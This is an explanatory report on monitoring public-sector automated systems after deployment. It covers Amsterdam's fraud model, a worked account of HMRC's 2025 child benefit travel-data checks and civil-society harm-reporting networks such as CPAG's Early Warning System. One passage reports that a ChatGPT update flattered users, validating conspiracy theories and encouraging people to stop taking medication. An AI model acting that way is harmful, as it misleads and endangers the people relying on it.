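# Post-deployment monitoring of public-sector AI: how warnings from civil society can lead to corrections

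## What post-deployment monitoring is and what outside organisations can see

Post-deployment monitoring means checking an AI system after an organisation has started to use it on real cases. It complements the testing that developers do before release, and ranges from automatic error counts to interviews with people the system affects. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) surveyed the practice for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), drawing on 87 papers and on workshops with more than 250 participants. They found that methods, good practice and even vocabulary were at an early stage.

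A *public body* is the department, agency or council that uses the system on claimants, tenants or families. Laws often call it the deployer. A *supplier*, which may be a company or another agency, builds or maintains the system. People who run into trouble often go first to a *frontline organisation*, such as an advice charity, law centre, shelter or union branch.

### Three systems

"AI" is a loose term for the systems public bodies use. In *What do we need to better understand government use of AI?*, an account of a roundtable with academics, lawyers and journalists, the British civic-technology charity mySociety warns that a narrow definition lets public bodies dismiss concerns by saying that a system is not really AI or that a human checks its output. It suggests asking what the technology does, how people use its output, whom it affects and what happens when something goes wrong. By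 that test, public-sector AI includes machine-learning models and text generators, but also rule-based software and programs that match one database against another, as in the UK child benefit checks of 2025.

A fraud flag picks out cases for a closer look. Amsterdam built one, called Smart Check, that scored new welfare applications on 15 data points but did not reject any by itself. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home.

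Programmers build an eligibility rule engine by turning regulations into conditions, which the software applies to each claim without learning from data. For example, one condition might count the wages a claimant receives in a calendar month. A cleaner paid every four weeks has thirteen paydays a year, so one month will usually include two of them. The engine, working as programmed, then records double her usual income for that month and cuts her benefit.

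A transcription tool turns a social worker's conversation with a family into text and often drafts the case note, but it makes no decisions. In 2025, 85 UK local authorities were using one such product, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article on interviews with social workers and managers by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute. One social worker, quoted in Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, had caught a draft that indicated suicidal ideation in a client who had never spoken of it. If the sentence had stayed in the file, a later reader could have taken it for fact.

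### Why a test before launch settles so little

Amsterdam tested more carefully than most. The city first ran its model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts re-examine the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. After the developers reweighted the training data, the gap nearly disappeared. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register stated that the model treated groups more equally than the existing procedure on almost all sensitive characteristics.

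A live pilot followed from June to August 2023. The model now wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. The number of investigations rose, but the chance that an investigation found anything barely changed. The city shelved the system that November.

The Amsterdam model flagged too many applications partly because its training data did not match the real caseload. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers had been flagging about 7 percent of real beneficiaries. A hypothetical model might catch 80 percent of faulty applications and wrongly flag 20 percent of sound ones. If half of all applications are faulty, 100 applications yield 40 correct flags and 10 wrong ones, so one flag in five is wrong. If only 7 in 100 are faulty, the same model yields about 6 correct flags and 19 wrong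 ones, so more than three flags in four are wrong. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags in Amsterdam, but it found no such easy explanation for the reversed bias.

Amsterdam checked for bias, but Rotterdam told the same journalists that it had never run code to test whether its own fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. The French social security agency CNAF also confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

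The results of even a good test go out of date. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited five years of records from Barcelona's public employment service, where staff use a supplier's search platform to shortlist job seekers. The gap between men and women in shortlisting shrank from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, so an audit of only the first year would have produced rather different findings from an audit of only the last. Text generators are also difficult to test because the same input can produce different output each time.

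### What public bodies and suppliers measure

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The right-hand column below applies them to a benefit fraud flag as an example.

| Category | Guiding question | For a fraud flag |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How often investigators find a real error in a flagged claim |
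| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages, or records that vanish between databases |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether investigators understand a score, and ever overrule it |
| Security | Is it safe against attack and misuse? | Leaks, or staff who look up their neighbours |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Whether the impact assessment exists and is current |
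| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Debt or eviction among people whose payments stopped |

Internal monitoring tends to focus on errors, uptime, security and compliance, which are recorded in logs and paperwork. Workshop participants called the temptation to look where data is easy to get the "streetlight effect". The survey found that the field still lacks agreed measures for effects on people's lives.

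Drift, which belongs under functionality, occurs when the cases a system handles come to differ from the data its developers built it on. For example, a fraud model might date from a time when most claimants had one employer and an uneven monthly income was a fair sign of a mistake. If delivery work spreads and uneven income becomes ordinary, the model starts to flag honest people. An analyst can spot the change in the inputs by comparing last month's claims with the training data. To learn whether the flags have got worse, she also needs *ground truth*, the correct answer for each case, but Rao and colleagues report that such answers often come late, cost a lot or never come. Investigators also mostly examine people the model flagged, so the fraud it misses stays hidden. A rule engine has no training data, but changes in working patterns can affect it in the same way.

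Some governments now require post-deployment monitoring. A 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to carry out "ongoing monitoring for performance and potential adverse impacts" of high-impact AI (quoted in ML Strategies, 2025). High-impact AI is roughly AI whose output is a main basis for decisions about rights or safety. Agencies reported 445 such uses, according to GovExec (2026), and had until April 3, 2026 to comply or stop using the AI. FedScoop described uneven results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Labor reported full compliance, while NASA was still developing monitoring protocols for its single high-impact use. The Department of Energy had reclassified two deployed uses as not high-impact, which released them from the requirements. The Departments of Homeland Security and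 Justice had published no update.

### What these measures miss

Logs cover the people who stay in the process. A claimant who drops her claim because she cannot face another demand for documents looks, in the data, like someone who no longer needs the money. Barcelona's records contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although that group made up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. Shortlisting rates could not have revealed this, because no rate can be calculated for a group with no entries. Galdón-Clavell found it by comparing the records with official labour statistics.

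Harm can also appear late or in another department's records, and functionality monitoring would miss it in both cases. A false statement in a case note may have no effect until a court reads it years later. Stopping a benefit can lead to rent arrears, which the housing department records but the benefits department never sees.

A model's accuracy figure also misses problems in the process around the model. For example, a letter can allow fourteen days for a reply but go to an old address. In Barcelona, men and women had statistically indistinguishable outcomes overall, but for jobs in the middle salary range, the shortlisting rate for women was only 0.786 of the rate for men. Auditors commonly treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning. Testing the software alone would have covered only how the platform ranked profiles, but the outcome also depended on the requirements employers set and the search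 words staff chose without recording them. The supplier disclosed the ranking method to neither the agency nor the auditor.

Sometimes the public body measures something other than quality. A social worker in the Professional Social Work Magazine article recalled that her team's conversations about transcription had mostly been about how people used it and how much time it saved, "rather than a quality aspect". The researchers found very little evidence of any kind on how the tools affect the people receiving care.

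Complaints only partly fill the gap. Rao and colleagues note that people do not report problems when reporting is a burden or when they do not know that they can, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that a system is working well.

Frontline organisations see much of what the logs don't record, because a caseworker can read the letter and the arrears notice and talk to the client. mySociety gives an example from the domestic violence sector, where 20 charities each reported one instance of a new trend. Together the reports revealed a recurring problem and suggested a possible solution, which no single charity could have done alone. But caseworkers may not know that software was involved, and they meet only people who seek help. An adviser with thirty similar cases cannot tell whether the system mishandled thirty people out of forty or out of four hundred thousand.

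### From a report to a correction

Six steps lie between a client's bad experience and a repaired system.

1. *Report.* A frontline organisation notes a *harm signal*, a report or a change in its numbers suggesting that a system may be hurting people, before anyone has established that it is. Several organisations may send their reports to one place for analysis, in a standing arrangement called a *monitoring network*.
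2. *Link to a system.* Someone works out whether software played a part, and which software. An *algorithm register*, a public list of the automated systems that a public body uses, can help if it is complete.
3. *Pattern.* Analysts ask whether the reports exceed what chance and ordinary error would produce. If a group files 40 percent of the reports, much depends on its *reference share*, its share of all the people subject to the system.
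4. *Escalation.* The warning goes to a body that can order, force or persuade the public body to act.
5. *Correction.* The public body changes something because of the problem.
6. *Check.* Someone finds out whether the change reached the people harmed and whether the harm stopped.

Real cases don't follow a fixed order. For example, a lawyer may escalate a single case and learn which system was behind it only from documents disclosed in court.

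A public body can truthfully claim a "correction" after changing very little, so it helps to distinguish five levels of correction. The example of the cleaner with two paydays in a month shows what each level would change and what it would not.

| Level | In the cleaner's case | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. One case repaired | The department recalculates her payment | Everyone else on four-weekly pay, and her own next double month |
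| 2. All similar cases repaired | A *look-back exercise* searches past decisions and repays everyone with the same loss, including people who never complained | The faulty rule |
| 3. Process or model changed | Programmers spread wages over the period in which people earned them | Past losses |
| 4. System suspended | Staff calculate by hand during an inquiry | Past losses, and perhaps the same rule on its return |
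| 5. System withdrawn | The department gives up the engine for good | Past losses, and any fault that its replacement shares |

A higher level does not include the lower ones. Amsterdam reached level five when it withdrew Smart Check, but withdrawal alone did not help an applicant whom investigators had already called in without cause.

### Whose job this is

In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) argue that governments should lead the monitoring of AI after deployment. They want information about where models are in use to be linked with information about how people use particular applications and about incidents and wider impacts. Civil society has done most of the monitoring so far, with limited capacity and poor access to company information. Governments can make reporting compulsory and use their authority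 to support follow-up. This matters because, on their reading, incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. One of their suggestions is an ombudsman to whom citizens could report AI harms.

Their argument mainly concerns governments monitoring companies. When a government deploys the system itself, the monitoring body and the deploying body may answer to the same minister, which is a reason to want reports from people who do not work for either. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) counts governments among the high-stakes deployers that owe outsiders information and access. The main objection to relying on outside reports is that a department that ought to find its own faults leaves that work to unpaid volunteers and the people it has harmed.

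Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, offer some evidence for the objection. They read 22 documents on a child-welfare risk score in Allegheny County, police cameras in Detroit and surveillance ordinances in Oakland. They conclude that agencies record public input in forms, such as attendance counts and coded feedback, that have no place for a demand not to use the system at all. Participants spend their own time and money, officials document their input, and the system goes ahead largely unchanged. Oakland was a partial exception. Because Pandey and Saxena chose their cases for contrast and worked from documents, they can describe this mechanism but not say how common it is. They also studied participation in decisions about systems, which differs from casework because a comment at a public meeting, unlike a documented underpayment, usually doesn't give a lawyer something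 to litigate.

The reply reported from mySociety's roundtable is that public participation should strengthen official oversight, not replace it. People should not have to become experts in every system that affects them, and public bodies remain responsible for showing that their technology is safe, fair and effective. This principle is surely right, but someone has to enforce it, as the American agencies that missed their deadline show. Much depends on the fourth and sixth steps. If nobody with power over the department receives the warning, and nobody checks what the department did with it, the charity has done unpaid quality control and its clients are no better off. The design of the reporting form also matters, because a form that only lets clients identify a wrong decision can lead to the first three levels of correction but gives them no way to argue that the system should be scrapped.

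## A worked example: the UK child benefit checks of 2025

Between August and October 2025 the British tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), stopped paying child benefit to 23,794 claimants because travel records suggested that they had left the country. Most of them were in fact entitled to it. HMRC had used a database match, which few people would call AI, but the case is unusually well documented. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, includes HMRC's weekly figures for the period when the problem grew.

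### The match and the pilot

About 6.9 million families receive child benefit, which comes to roughly £45 a week for two children. Claimants must normally live in the UK, but they rarely have to confirm that they still do. HMRC can accept a claim for a newborn and hear nothing more until the child turns 16. In 2021 HMRC began talks with the Home Office, the interior ministry, which collects passenger details from airlines.

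HMRC sends the Home Office claimants' names, dates of birth, addresses and National Insurance numbers. The Home Office checks these against its travel data and tells HMRC which claimants seem to have been abroad for 12 weeks or more. HMRC staff then open an enquiry and ask for proof of residence.

Both departments knew that the data had gaps. Airlines supply passenger details before departure, so someone who cancels at the last minute can appear to have left. The match also covered only flights, so a family that flew out and took the ferry home seemed never to have returned. The Home Office advised HMRC that it could use the data to start an enquiry but not to settle where anyone lived.

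A pilot ran from March to December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC dropped 79 for routine reasons, such as the claimant having died, and another 527 because payroll tax records (Pay As You Earn, or PAYE) showed that the claimant still had a job in the UK. It opened enquiries into the other 3,656 claimants and immediately stopped their payments. Of these, 61 percent proved ineligible, compared with about 50 percent in HMRC's other child benefit checks. HMRC forecast savings of £366 million over five years, and a cross-government board recommended a wider rollout.

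The pilot also stopped payments to 1,411 eligible families while they proved that they lived in the UK. HMRC had foreseen some of this, but its equality assessment called the effect on such families a "small additional administrational burden".

### Three changes before the rollout

In May 2025 a workshop of operations, analysis and policy staff moved the employment check from the start of the process to the end, so HMRC stopped payments before looking for evidence of a job. John-Paul Marks, HMRC's chief executive, told MPs in the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the aim was to streamline the work as it grew. The National Audit Office heard a more specific reason. HMRC used temporary staff because experienced staff were not available in time, and it thought payroll records were too difficult for the temporary staff to interpret.

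The workshop also lengthened the form for anyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, from 14 questions on 5 pages in the pilot to 73 questions on 14 pages. HMRC wanted more detail about people with residence rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement, but it sent the form to British citizens as well. It did not test the form or consult its own customer service specialists.

The third change, which nobody had planned, was that the Home Office searched five years of travel data instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. HMRC noticed only after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants who matched had stayed about the same. Parents had to account for holidays for which they had long since thrown away the boarding passes. In some cases the child had not been born at the time of the supposed absence.

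HMRC did not tell the cross-government board about the changes it had planned, and its agreement did not require it to. No single senior official was responsible for the project.

The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as they stood in April 2026:

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Eligible after an enquiry | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
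| Cleared by the employment check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The last two groups of eligible claimants comprise 14,156 people, or 59 percent of the rollout. HMRC blamed the missing employment check, but that is only part of the explanation. The check later cleared 5,327 people, well under half of those eligible. In the pilot, HMRC ran the check first, and it identified only 527 of 1,938 eligible claimants because payroll records do not cover the self-employed or people without a job. Many of the 8,829 eligible claimants not cleared in the rollout would probably have lost their payments under the pilot's rules too.

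Both main percentages are uncertain. HMRC ended the claims of people who did not reply, so the 38 percent includes some whose residence nobody established. HMRC also later let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so it may have counted some ineligible people as eligible. In January 2026 Marks told the Treasury Committee that 71 percent were eligible. Two months later he cut the figure to about 60 percent, after analysts found that HMRC had counted cases it never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

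HMRC told the auditors that staff, not software, took every decision to open an enquiry, suspend a payment or end a claim. mySociety had warned about this kind of answer. It may well be accurate, but by October staff were opening more than 4,000 enquiries a week, and HMRC had postponed the check most likely to contradict the match, so staff who stopped a payment had little evidence besides the match.

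### What the telephone calls showed

HMRC tracked eligible and ineligible claims and the losses it had prevented. It had no targets or direct measures for how claimants were faring, but it counted their calls. The National Audit Office compared the number of calls with the number of enquiries active each week.

| Week beginning (2025) | New enquiries | Active enquiries | Calls handled | Calls as share of active enquiries |
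|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July | 219 | 219 | 1 | 0% |
| 4 August | 431 | 646 | 14 | 2% |
| 11 August | 312 | 871 | 85 | 10% |
| 18 August | 300 | 1,107 | 102 | 9% |
| 25 August | 240 | 1,325 | 87 | 7% |
| 1 September | 229 | 1,534 | 74 | 5% |
| 8 September | 268 | 1,755 | 141 | 8% |
| 15 September | 1,438 | 3,038 | 132 | 4% |
| 22 September | 2,520 | 5,252 | 403 | 8% |
| 29 September | 3,607 | 8,668 | 1,131 | 13% |
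| 6 October | 4,024 | 12,507 | 1,486 | 12% |
| 13 October | 4,599 | 16,850 | 2,156 | 13% |
| 20 October | 5,240 | 21,769 | 2,798 | 13% |
| 27 October | 743 | 20,004 | 3,205 | 16% |
| 3 November | 0 | 15,015 | 2,803 | 19% |

In the week of 29 September, calls nearly tripled, from 403 to 1,131. They rose from 8 to 13 percent of active enquiries and never fell below 12 percent again. HMRC opened 14,606 of the table's 24,170 new enquiries after that week. About 370 of these, from the end of October, did not involve a suspension. So if HMRC had stopped on the first weekend of October, about 14,200 claimants would have kept their payments that autumn. If 59 percent of them were eligible, as in the rollout overall, that is about 8,400 people.

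This is easier to say in hindsight. The share had already reached 10 percent in the week of 11 August, based on just 85 calls, and then fell. A manager who stopped the programme whenever the share reached 10 percent would have stopped it in its third week on very little evidence. HMRC was also expanding the work more than tenfold and expected calls to rise.

Dividing calls by active enquiries only roughly adjusts for the expansion, because an enquiry enters the total as soon as HMRC opens it, but the claimant cannot call until the letter arrives. This delay probably helps explain why the share dropped to 4 percent in the first week of the expansion, and part of the later rise may be due to those letters arriving. One way to allow for the delay is to divide each week's calls by the *previous* week's active enquiries. This gives 13 percent for both the August peak and the week of 22 September,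 and 22 percent for the week of 29 September. The jump remains after the adjustment, although nobody had chosen either measure, or a threshold for it, in advance. Statistical tests can help to set such a threshold.

A clear jump in calls would not have been enough for HMRC to identify the problem, but it would have justified looking up the payroll records of fifty callers. An experienced officer could have done this quickly, and it would probably have exposed the missing check while most of the letters were still unsent.

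The number of complaints did not reveal the problem. HMRC told the auditors that complaints about child benefit had not increased, but it was looking at complaints about child benefit claims overall. The suspended claimants were about 0.3 percent of all claiming families, so a problem that was severe for them could easily go unnoticed in the total. A parent whose money has stopped is also likely to call the number on the letter or start collecting bank statements first, and may not have the energy to make a formal complaint later.

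HMRC also cited the low compensation as reassuring. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 to 51 claimants, about £63 each. Claimants had to show financial loss or distress to receive any compensation, so this figure too depends on who came forward.

### Who carried the warning

Claimants were the first to raise the problem, by phone, and some also contacted their MPs. According to the National Audit Office's timeline, the issues became apparent in mid-October through contact from claimants and representations from MPs. *Child Benefit* (Tomlinson, 2026), a written answer from the Treasury minister responsible, also dates HMRC's discovery to mid-October and says that ministers heard about it in late October.

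The Detail, an investigative news site in Northern Ireland, published the first press story on Sunday 26 October. *HMRC crackdown wrongly targets Northern Irish families using Dublin Airport* (The Detail, 2025) described families whom HMRC had taken for emigrants after they flew through Dublin, and quoted Dáire Hughes, an MP representing 14 of them. By then HMRC had apologised, restored 180 payments and promised to check payroll records before suspending anyone's payments. Two days later, a joint investigation by the Guardian and The Detail, *Families wrongly stripped of child benefit in HMRC fraud crackdown* (O'Carroll and Butterly, 2025), reported cases across the rest of the UK.

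Advice organisations played a surprisingly small part at this stage. HMRC funds Advice NI to give independent advice on tax and benefits. In The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate*, Advice NI says it had no advance notice of the checks and could have pointed out the risk to Northern Irish claimants. Emails in The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* show a benefits adviser asking HMRC in October whether such checks existed, after journalists had begun to ask questions. HMRC's only evidence of earlier consultation was an online meeting in January 2025, without minutes, about measures in the previous autumn's Budget. Law Centre NI, a legal advice charity, said the suspensions were arguably unlawful. When HMRC lifted them, it credited the media reports and written questions in Parliament with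 raising the concerns.

These influences are hard to separate. HMRC says the calls alerted it in mid-October, before any story appeared, and that the repairs followed. The weekly figures fit this account badly. HMRC opened 5,240 new enquiries in the week of 20 October, more than in any other week, even though it already knew that something was wrong. It opened 743 in the following week, which began the day after the first story. I would not call this proof, because HMRC needed time to retrain staff and may have been about to stop anyway.

 

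The timing suggests that publicity, or the journalists' questions before it, helped persuade HMRC to call a halt after it became aware of the problem. Hughes credited his own party's MPs, according to The Canary. The Treasury Committee's effect is easier to trace, because its chair wrote to HMRC for an explanation and Marks has reported figures to the committee ever since.

### Northern Ireland: a misleading count and two clear stories

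HMRC first reported that 346 of the suspended claimants, about 1.5 percent, lived in Northern Ireland. Northern Ireland has roughly 3 percent of the UK's population and probably a similar share of claimants, so an analyst comparing the two percentages would have concluded that the checks affected relatively few claimants there. HMRC later corrected the number to about 800. In a letter to the Treasury Committee, Marks (2026) gave the final figure as 826, or 3.5 percent, which is still close to the share one would expect if nothing were wrong.

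Northern Ireland stood out for how often the checks were wrong about people. Of the 826 claimants there, 744 (90 percent) were eligible, compared with about 60 percent across the UK. Those outcomes took months to emerge, but two families' accounts had already shown the fault in October.

A Belfast mother, whom The Detail calls Maria, flew from Belfast to Italy and came home through Dublin. There are no passport checks on the Irish land border, so the Home Office had no record of her return. Mark Toal, a health worker in Belfast, took his family to England in 2022 through Dublin Airport. In his case, the flight home from England to Dublin looked like emigration. Anyone who knows the border can tell from either case what went wrong and that it would happen again.

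HMRC could have found the problem in its own pilot by analysing the Northern Irish cases separately. Figures obtained by The Detail show that only 28 of the 129 Northern Irish families flagged in the pilot had left, so the match was wrong about 78 percent of them, compared with 43 percent across the UK. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had included only about 140 Northern Irish cases, perhaps too few for the fault to show. This is hard to accept, because there were 101 errors among the 129 families, when the UK rate would have produced about 55.

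### What HMRC changed

HMRC made its first corrections within two to four weeks of the problems emerging. It trained the temporary staff to run a simplified employment check on the open enquiries, and had restored 5,327 payments this way by mid-November. Other claimants could confirm their eligibility by telephone. HMRC apologised, backdated the payments of eligible families and gave people four more weeks to reply. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of October and did not resume until March.

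HMRC therefore reached the first four of the five levels of correction, but it never considered the match itself a failure. In mid-November it told the Cabinet Office that the data exchange was working "as expected" and that about 64 percent of cases would prove ineligible, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

HMRC had settled 76 percent of the eligible claimants' cases by mid-November and 93 percent by the end of December, when roughly 1,000 were still waiting. HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how long families had gone without money on average, because it had not kept the data. The auditors recommended that HMRC measure claimants' experience as well as the fraud it detects.

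### The restart

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, and raised this to 100 in the second half of April. The employment check now comes first. Claimants have at least a month to reply before HMRC stops any payments, and most have a much shorter form to fill in. The Home Office has added ferry and Channel Tunnel journeys to the match. In the first months, a separate team checked the handling of every case, and staff rang claimants to find out whether they had understood the letters.

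Advice organisations had more influence on this stage. The Detail reports that HMRC showed them its new letters in December 2025, and that one adviser suggested asking people whether they had actually travelled. The new form provides for people who did not travel as planned. Advisers also objected to the one-month deadline and the demand for bank statements, but HMRC kept both.

HMRC has only partly fixed the Northern Irish fault. It now excludes Northern Irish claimants whose recorded journey was to Ireland, which resolves cases like Toal's. At first it also excluded those who had flown elsewhere, but it brought them back in April because their rate of ineligible claims was similar to the rest of the UK's. A parent who flies from Belfast to Italy and returns through Dublin can therefore still come up as a match. The employment check would clear Maria, who has a job, but a self-employed neighbour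 who made the same trip could still get a letter, though her payments would continue while she answered it.

In his letter of September 2026, Marks accepted all of the National Audit Office's recommendations and reported that the checks had returned to normal operation. HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July, so it had gone well beyond 100 a week. It had closed about 650 of them and found the claimant ineligible in almost half, which Marks compared favourably with 39 percent in the first rollout. The comparison is premature because an early rate is a poor guide to the final one. In the first rollout, HMRC took longer to close the ineligible cases, so the rate among closed cases rose from 8 percent in December to 41 percent in February.

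The Public Accounts Committee's *HMRC's anti-fraud intervention on child benefit* is a further parliamentary inquiry into the case. HMRC expects to save less than the £350 million it forecast, and proposes to make up some of the difference by searching a longer period of travel data. Marks promised safeguards to stop HMRC from enquiring into absences from before a claim began or investigating the same absence twice, but more parents may have to find proof of old holidays.

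## Setting up a network that collects reports of harm

The families who lost child benefit in 2025 took their cases to HMRC's telephone line, MPs and journalists, and each of these routes revealed only part of the problem. A monitoring network collects such cases in one place. Whoever sets one up has to decide who runs it, who may report, what a report contains, how to recruit and keep people who report, who reads the reports, and what result will lead the network to act.

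### Reports, aggregation and action

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) offers a general design for such networks. People affected by one particular system report specific experiences with it. An administrator combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves, and acts if the combined reports show a problem of a certain kind, such as an unusual number of refusals in one group.

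Most existing collections fall outside this definition. Public databases of AI incidents gather news about any system anywhere, so they are useful for counting events by type but not for describing how one system behaves. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find faults, usually deal with each fault separately. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for AI in mainstream use that has all three parts.

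Individual reports can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT, and users soon complained online that it validated conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The company withdrew the update about a week later. That fault was well suited to social media because it seemed to affect everyone and screenshots of it were entertaining. Someone has to look for faults that affect fewer people and are less interesting to share, such as a rule that miscounts the wages of people paid every four weeks.

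Pooling reports helps because a person who receives one strange decision often cannot tell whether it was an accident. Ride-hailing drivers, for example, had long suspected that they were underpaid. A tool called FairFare pooled their pay data and gave them average rates, which helped them to organise and, according to Dai and colleagues, had a direct effect on legislation. However, Dai and colleagues argue from chosen examples in a position paper and do not report a trial of the whole scheme.

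### Who runs it

The administrator can be the system's owner, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider. The table applies this distinction to a transcription tool that a council has bought for its social workers.

| Administrator | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (the supplier) | Knows when each update went out, can gather more data and can repair the software | May define the problem narrowly, ignore the findings or keep them private |
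| User (the council) | Holds the drafts and the final records, can change its rules for staff and can press the supplier | Cannot repair the software, and may not want to admit that it bought a poor product |
| Outsider (an advice charity or union branch) | Can go to the press or to court, and has no stake in the product | Knows little beyond what the reports contain, cannot change anything directly and may run out of money |

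A public body that builds its own system, as Amsterdam did, both owns and uses it. It has full access to the facts about the system, but it is responsible for every fault and has no supplier to complain to.

Dai and colleagues do not say which arrangement is best. An outsider seems the safer choice to collect reports about benefit decisions, because claimants may hesitate to complain about a department to that same department. The council has a stronger case for collecting reports about transcription tools, because an outsider cannot compare a draft with the note that went on file. Either way, outside groups need information from the public body. For example, a charity with thirty reports needs the department to say how many people it put through the same process.

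### The Early Warning System

The Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG), a British charity, has run a network of this kind, called the Early Warning System, since 2013. It collects reports of problems across the whole benefit system, whether or not software caused them. These include problems with universal credit, the main benefit for people of working age.

CPAG's Scottish branch started the system as a wave of benefit cuts took effect. According to CPAG's *10 years of the Early Warning System*, the first grant paid for a policy officer and a welfare rights officer. An early account by CPAG's Hanna McCulloch describes 85 frontline advisers who sent cases through an online form. Staff also analysed calls to the charity's advice line and interviewed low-income families. The system later expanded to the rest of the UK. CPAG's *About the Early Warning System* lists three current sources: enquiries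 to the advice service, anonymous submissions from advisers, and cases from the charity's other projects. In Scotland, CPAG also invites housing officers and support workers to report, and members of the public can use a separate form.

The advice line is a clever source of reports. Advisers call it when they are stuck on a client's case and need an expert. The call produces a report without anyone having to fill in a form, and the adviser gets help in return.

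CPAG's early figures are hard to use as statistics. McCulloch reported that more than half of the cases involved misinformation or maladministration, while in the ten-year account the first finding was more than one in three. Both figures may be right for different dates or definitions, but neither account includes the number of cases or the rule staff used to classify them. Neither figure is an error rate for claimants in general.

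*The Early Warning System* (Pybus, Page and colleagues, 2021) examined what the cases could show during the COVID-19 pandemic. It sorted problems by theme and illustrated each with short case studies. Because advisers choose what to send, the system can detect problems anywhere in social security, including ones no researcher had asked about. That freedom also makes the data "unpredictable and expansive" and hard to analyse by conventional methods.

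One example from Pybus and colleagues is quite persuasive. At the start of the first lockdown, the government told people in general terms to claim universal credit, but advisers' cases showed that some families who did so ended up worse off. The researchers write that this evidence, together with evidence from other organisations, led directly to a change in the official advice. Their weaker second example is the government's decision to lower the maximum deduction for debts from 30 to 25 percent of a claimant's universal credit. They call this partly a response to the system's evidence but give no evidence from inside the government, and one of the four authors worked for CPAG.

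The government had suspended its work-search requirements for three months. When it brought them back, the system received more cases of stopped payments, though fewer than before the pandemic. Pybus and colleagues suggest that the number may have stayed lower because officials kept their promise to apply the requirements with a light touch. But it would also have been lower if fewer claimants were reaching advisers during lockdown.

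Pybus and colleagues point out that advisers may stop reporting a problem once they have come to accept it as normal. CPAG can then ask the network for examples to find out whether advisers are encountering it. Such a request can establish that the problem exists, but it also distorts the count by prompting more reports. A network should therefore mark which reports were unprompted.

CPAG's *EWS eBulletin* (2025) tells advisers each month what became of their cases. In January 2025 some of the cases went into written evidence to MPs on the risks of using AI in fraud investigations. By July many advisers had sent in cases like one that a court had already decided, SSWP v MJ. CPAG showed the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) that its staff were not applying the judgment and asked for guidance. When the guidance came, CPAG questioned its accuracy, and the DWP issued a new version in October.

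The network had done similar work three years earlier. CPAG had already won a test case about claimants who receive two monthly pay packets within one universal credit assessment period, a problem closely related to the cleaner's. In May 2022, advisers' cases showed that such claimants were still having trouble, and CPAG passed the cases to its lawyers (CPAG, 2022). So a network can also check whether a correction has reached people, which is the last of the six steps from a report to a correction.

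CPAG in Scotland has met the DWP regularly since its first findings and credits the meetings with improvements in training and guidance. It also compares the work to "bopping moles", because a new administrative problem appears whenever officials resolve an old one. Raising problems with the department case by case gets faults repaired, but it may not address their underlying causes.

### Narrow networks and broad ones

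The3million, an organisation for EU citizens in the UK, collects reports about one kind of system, the online immigration records now called eVisas. The Home Office has replaced physical proof of immigration status with these records, which people must show to employers, landlords and airlines. The3million launched its Report-It form in December 2020, at first only for people with status under the EU Settlement Scheme, the residence scheme set up after Brexit. According to the3million's *eVisa Problems* (2026), in June 2024 the group and the Immigration Law Practitioners' Association added a form for people with other kinds of status, and the group has since added a third.

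The3million's *The Digital Status Crisis*, published in October 2025, draws on 1,877 reports from people directly affected. The group warns that this sample is self-selected, because people have to know that the organisation exists, find the form and be willing to share their data. Official figures could help to show how much the forms miss, but the government has refused to disclose how many error reports the Home Office receives.

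AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Berlin, chose a much broader scope. Its form invites reports of discrimination by any automated or partly automated decision, from job applications and loans to social benefits and policing. AlgorithmWatch announced the form in May 2025 in *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025), promising to investigate the reports and confront providers and politicians with the evidence. A single report can be a good lead for an investigative journalist, but a hundred reports spread over ninety systems would be too few per system to show a pattern in any of them.

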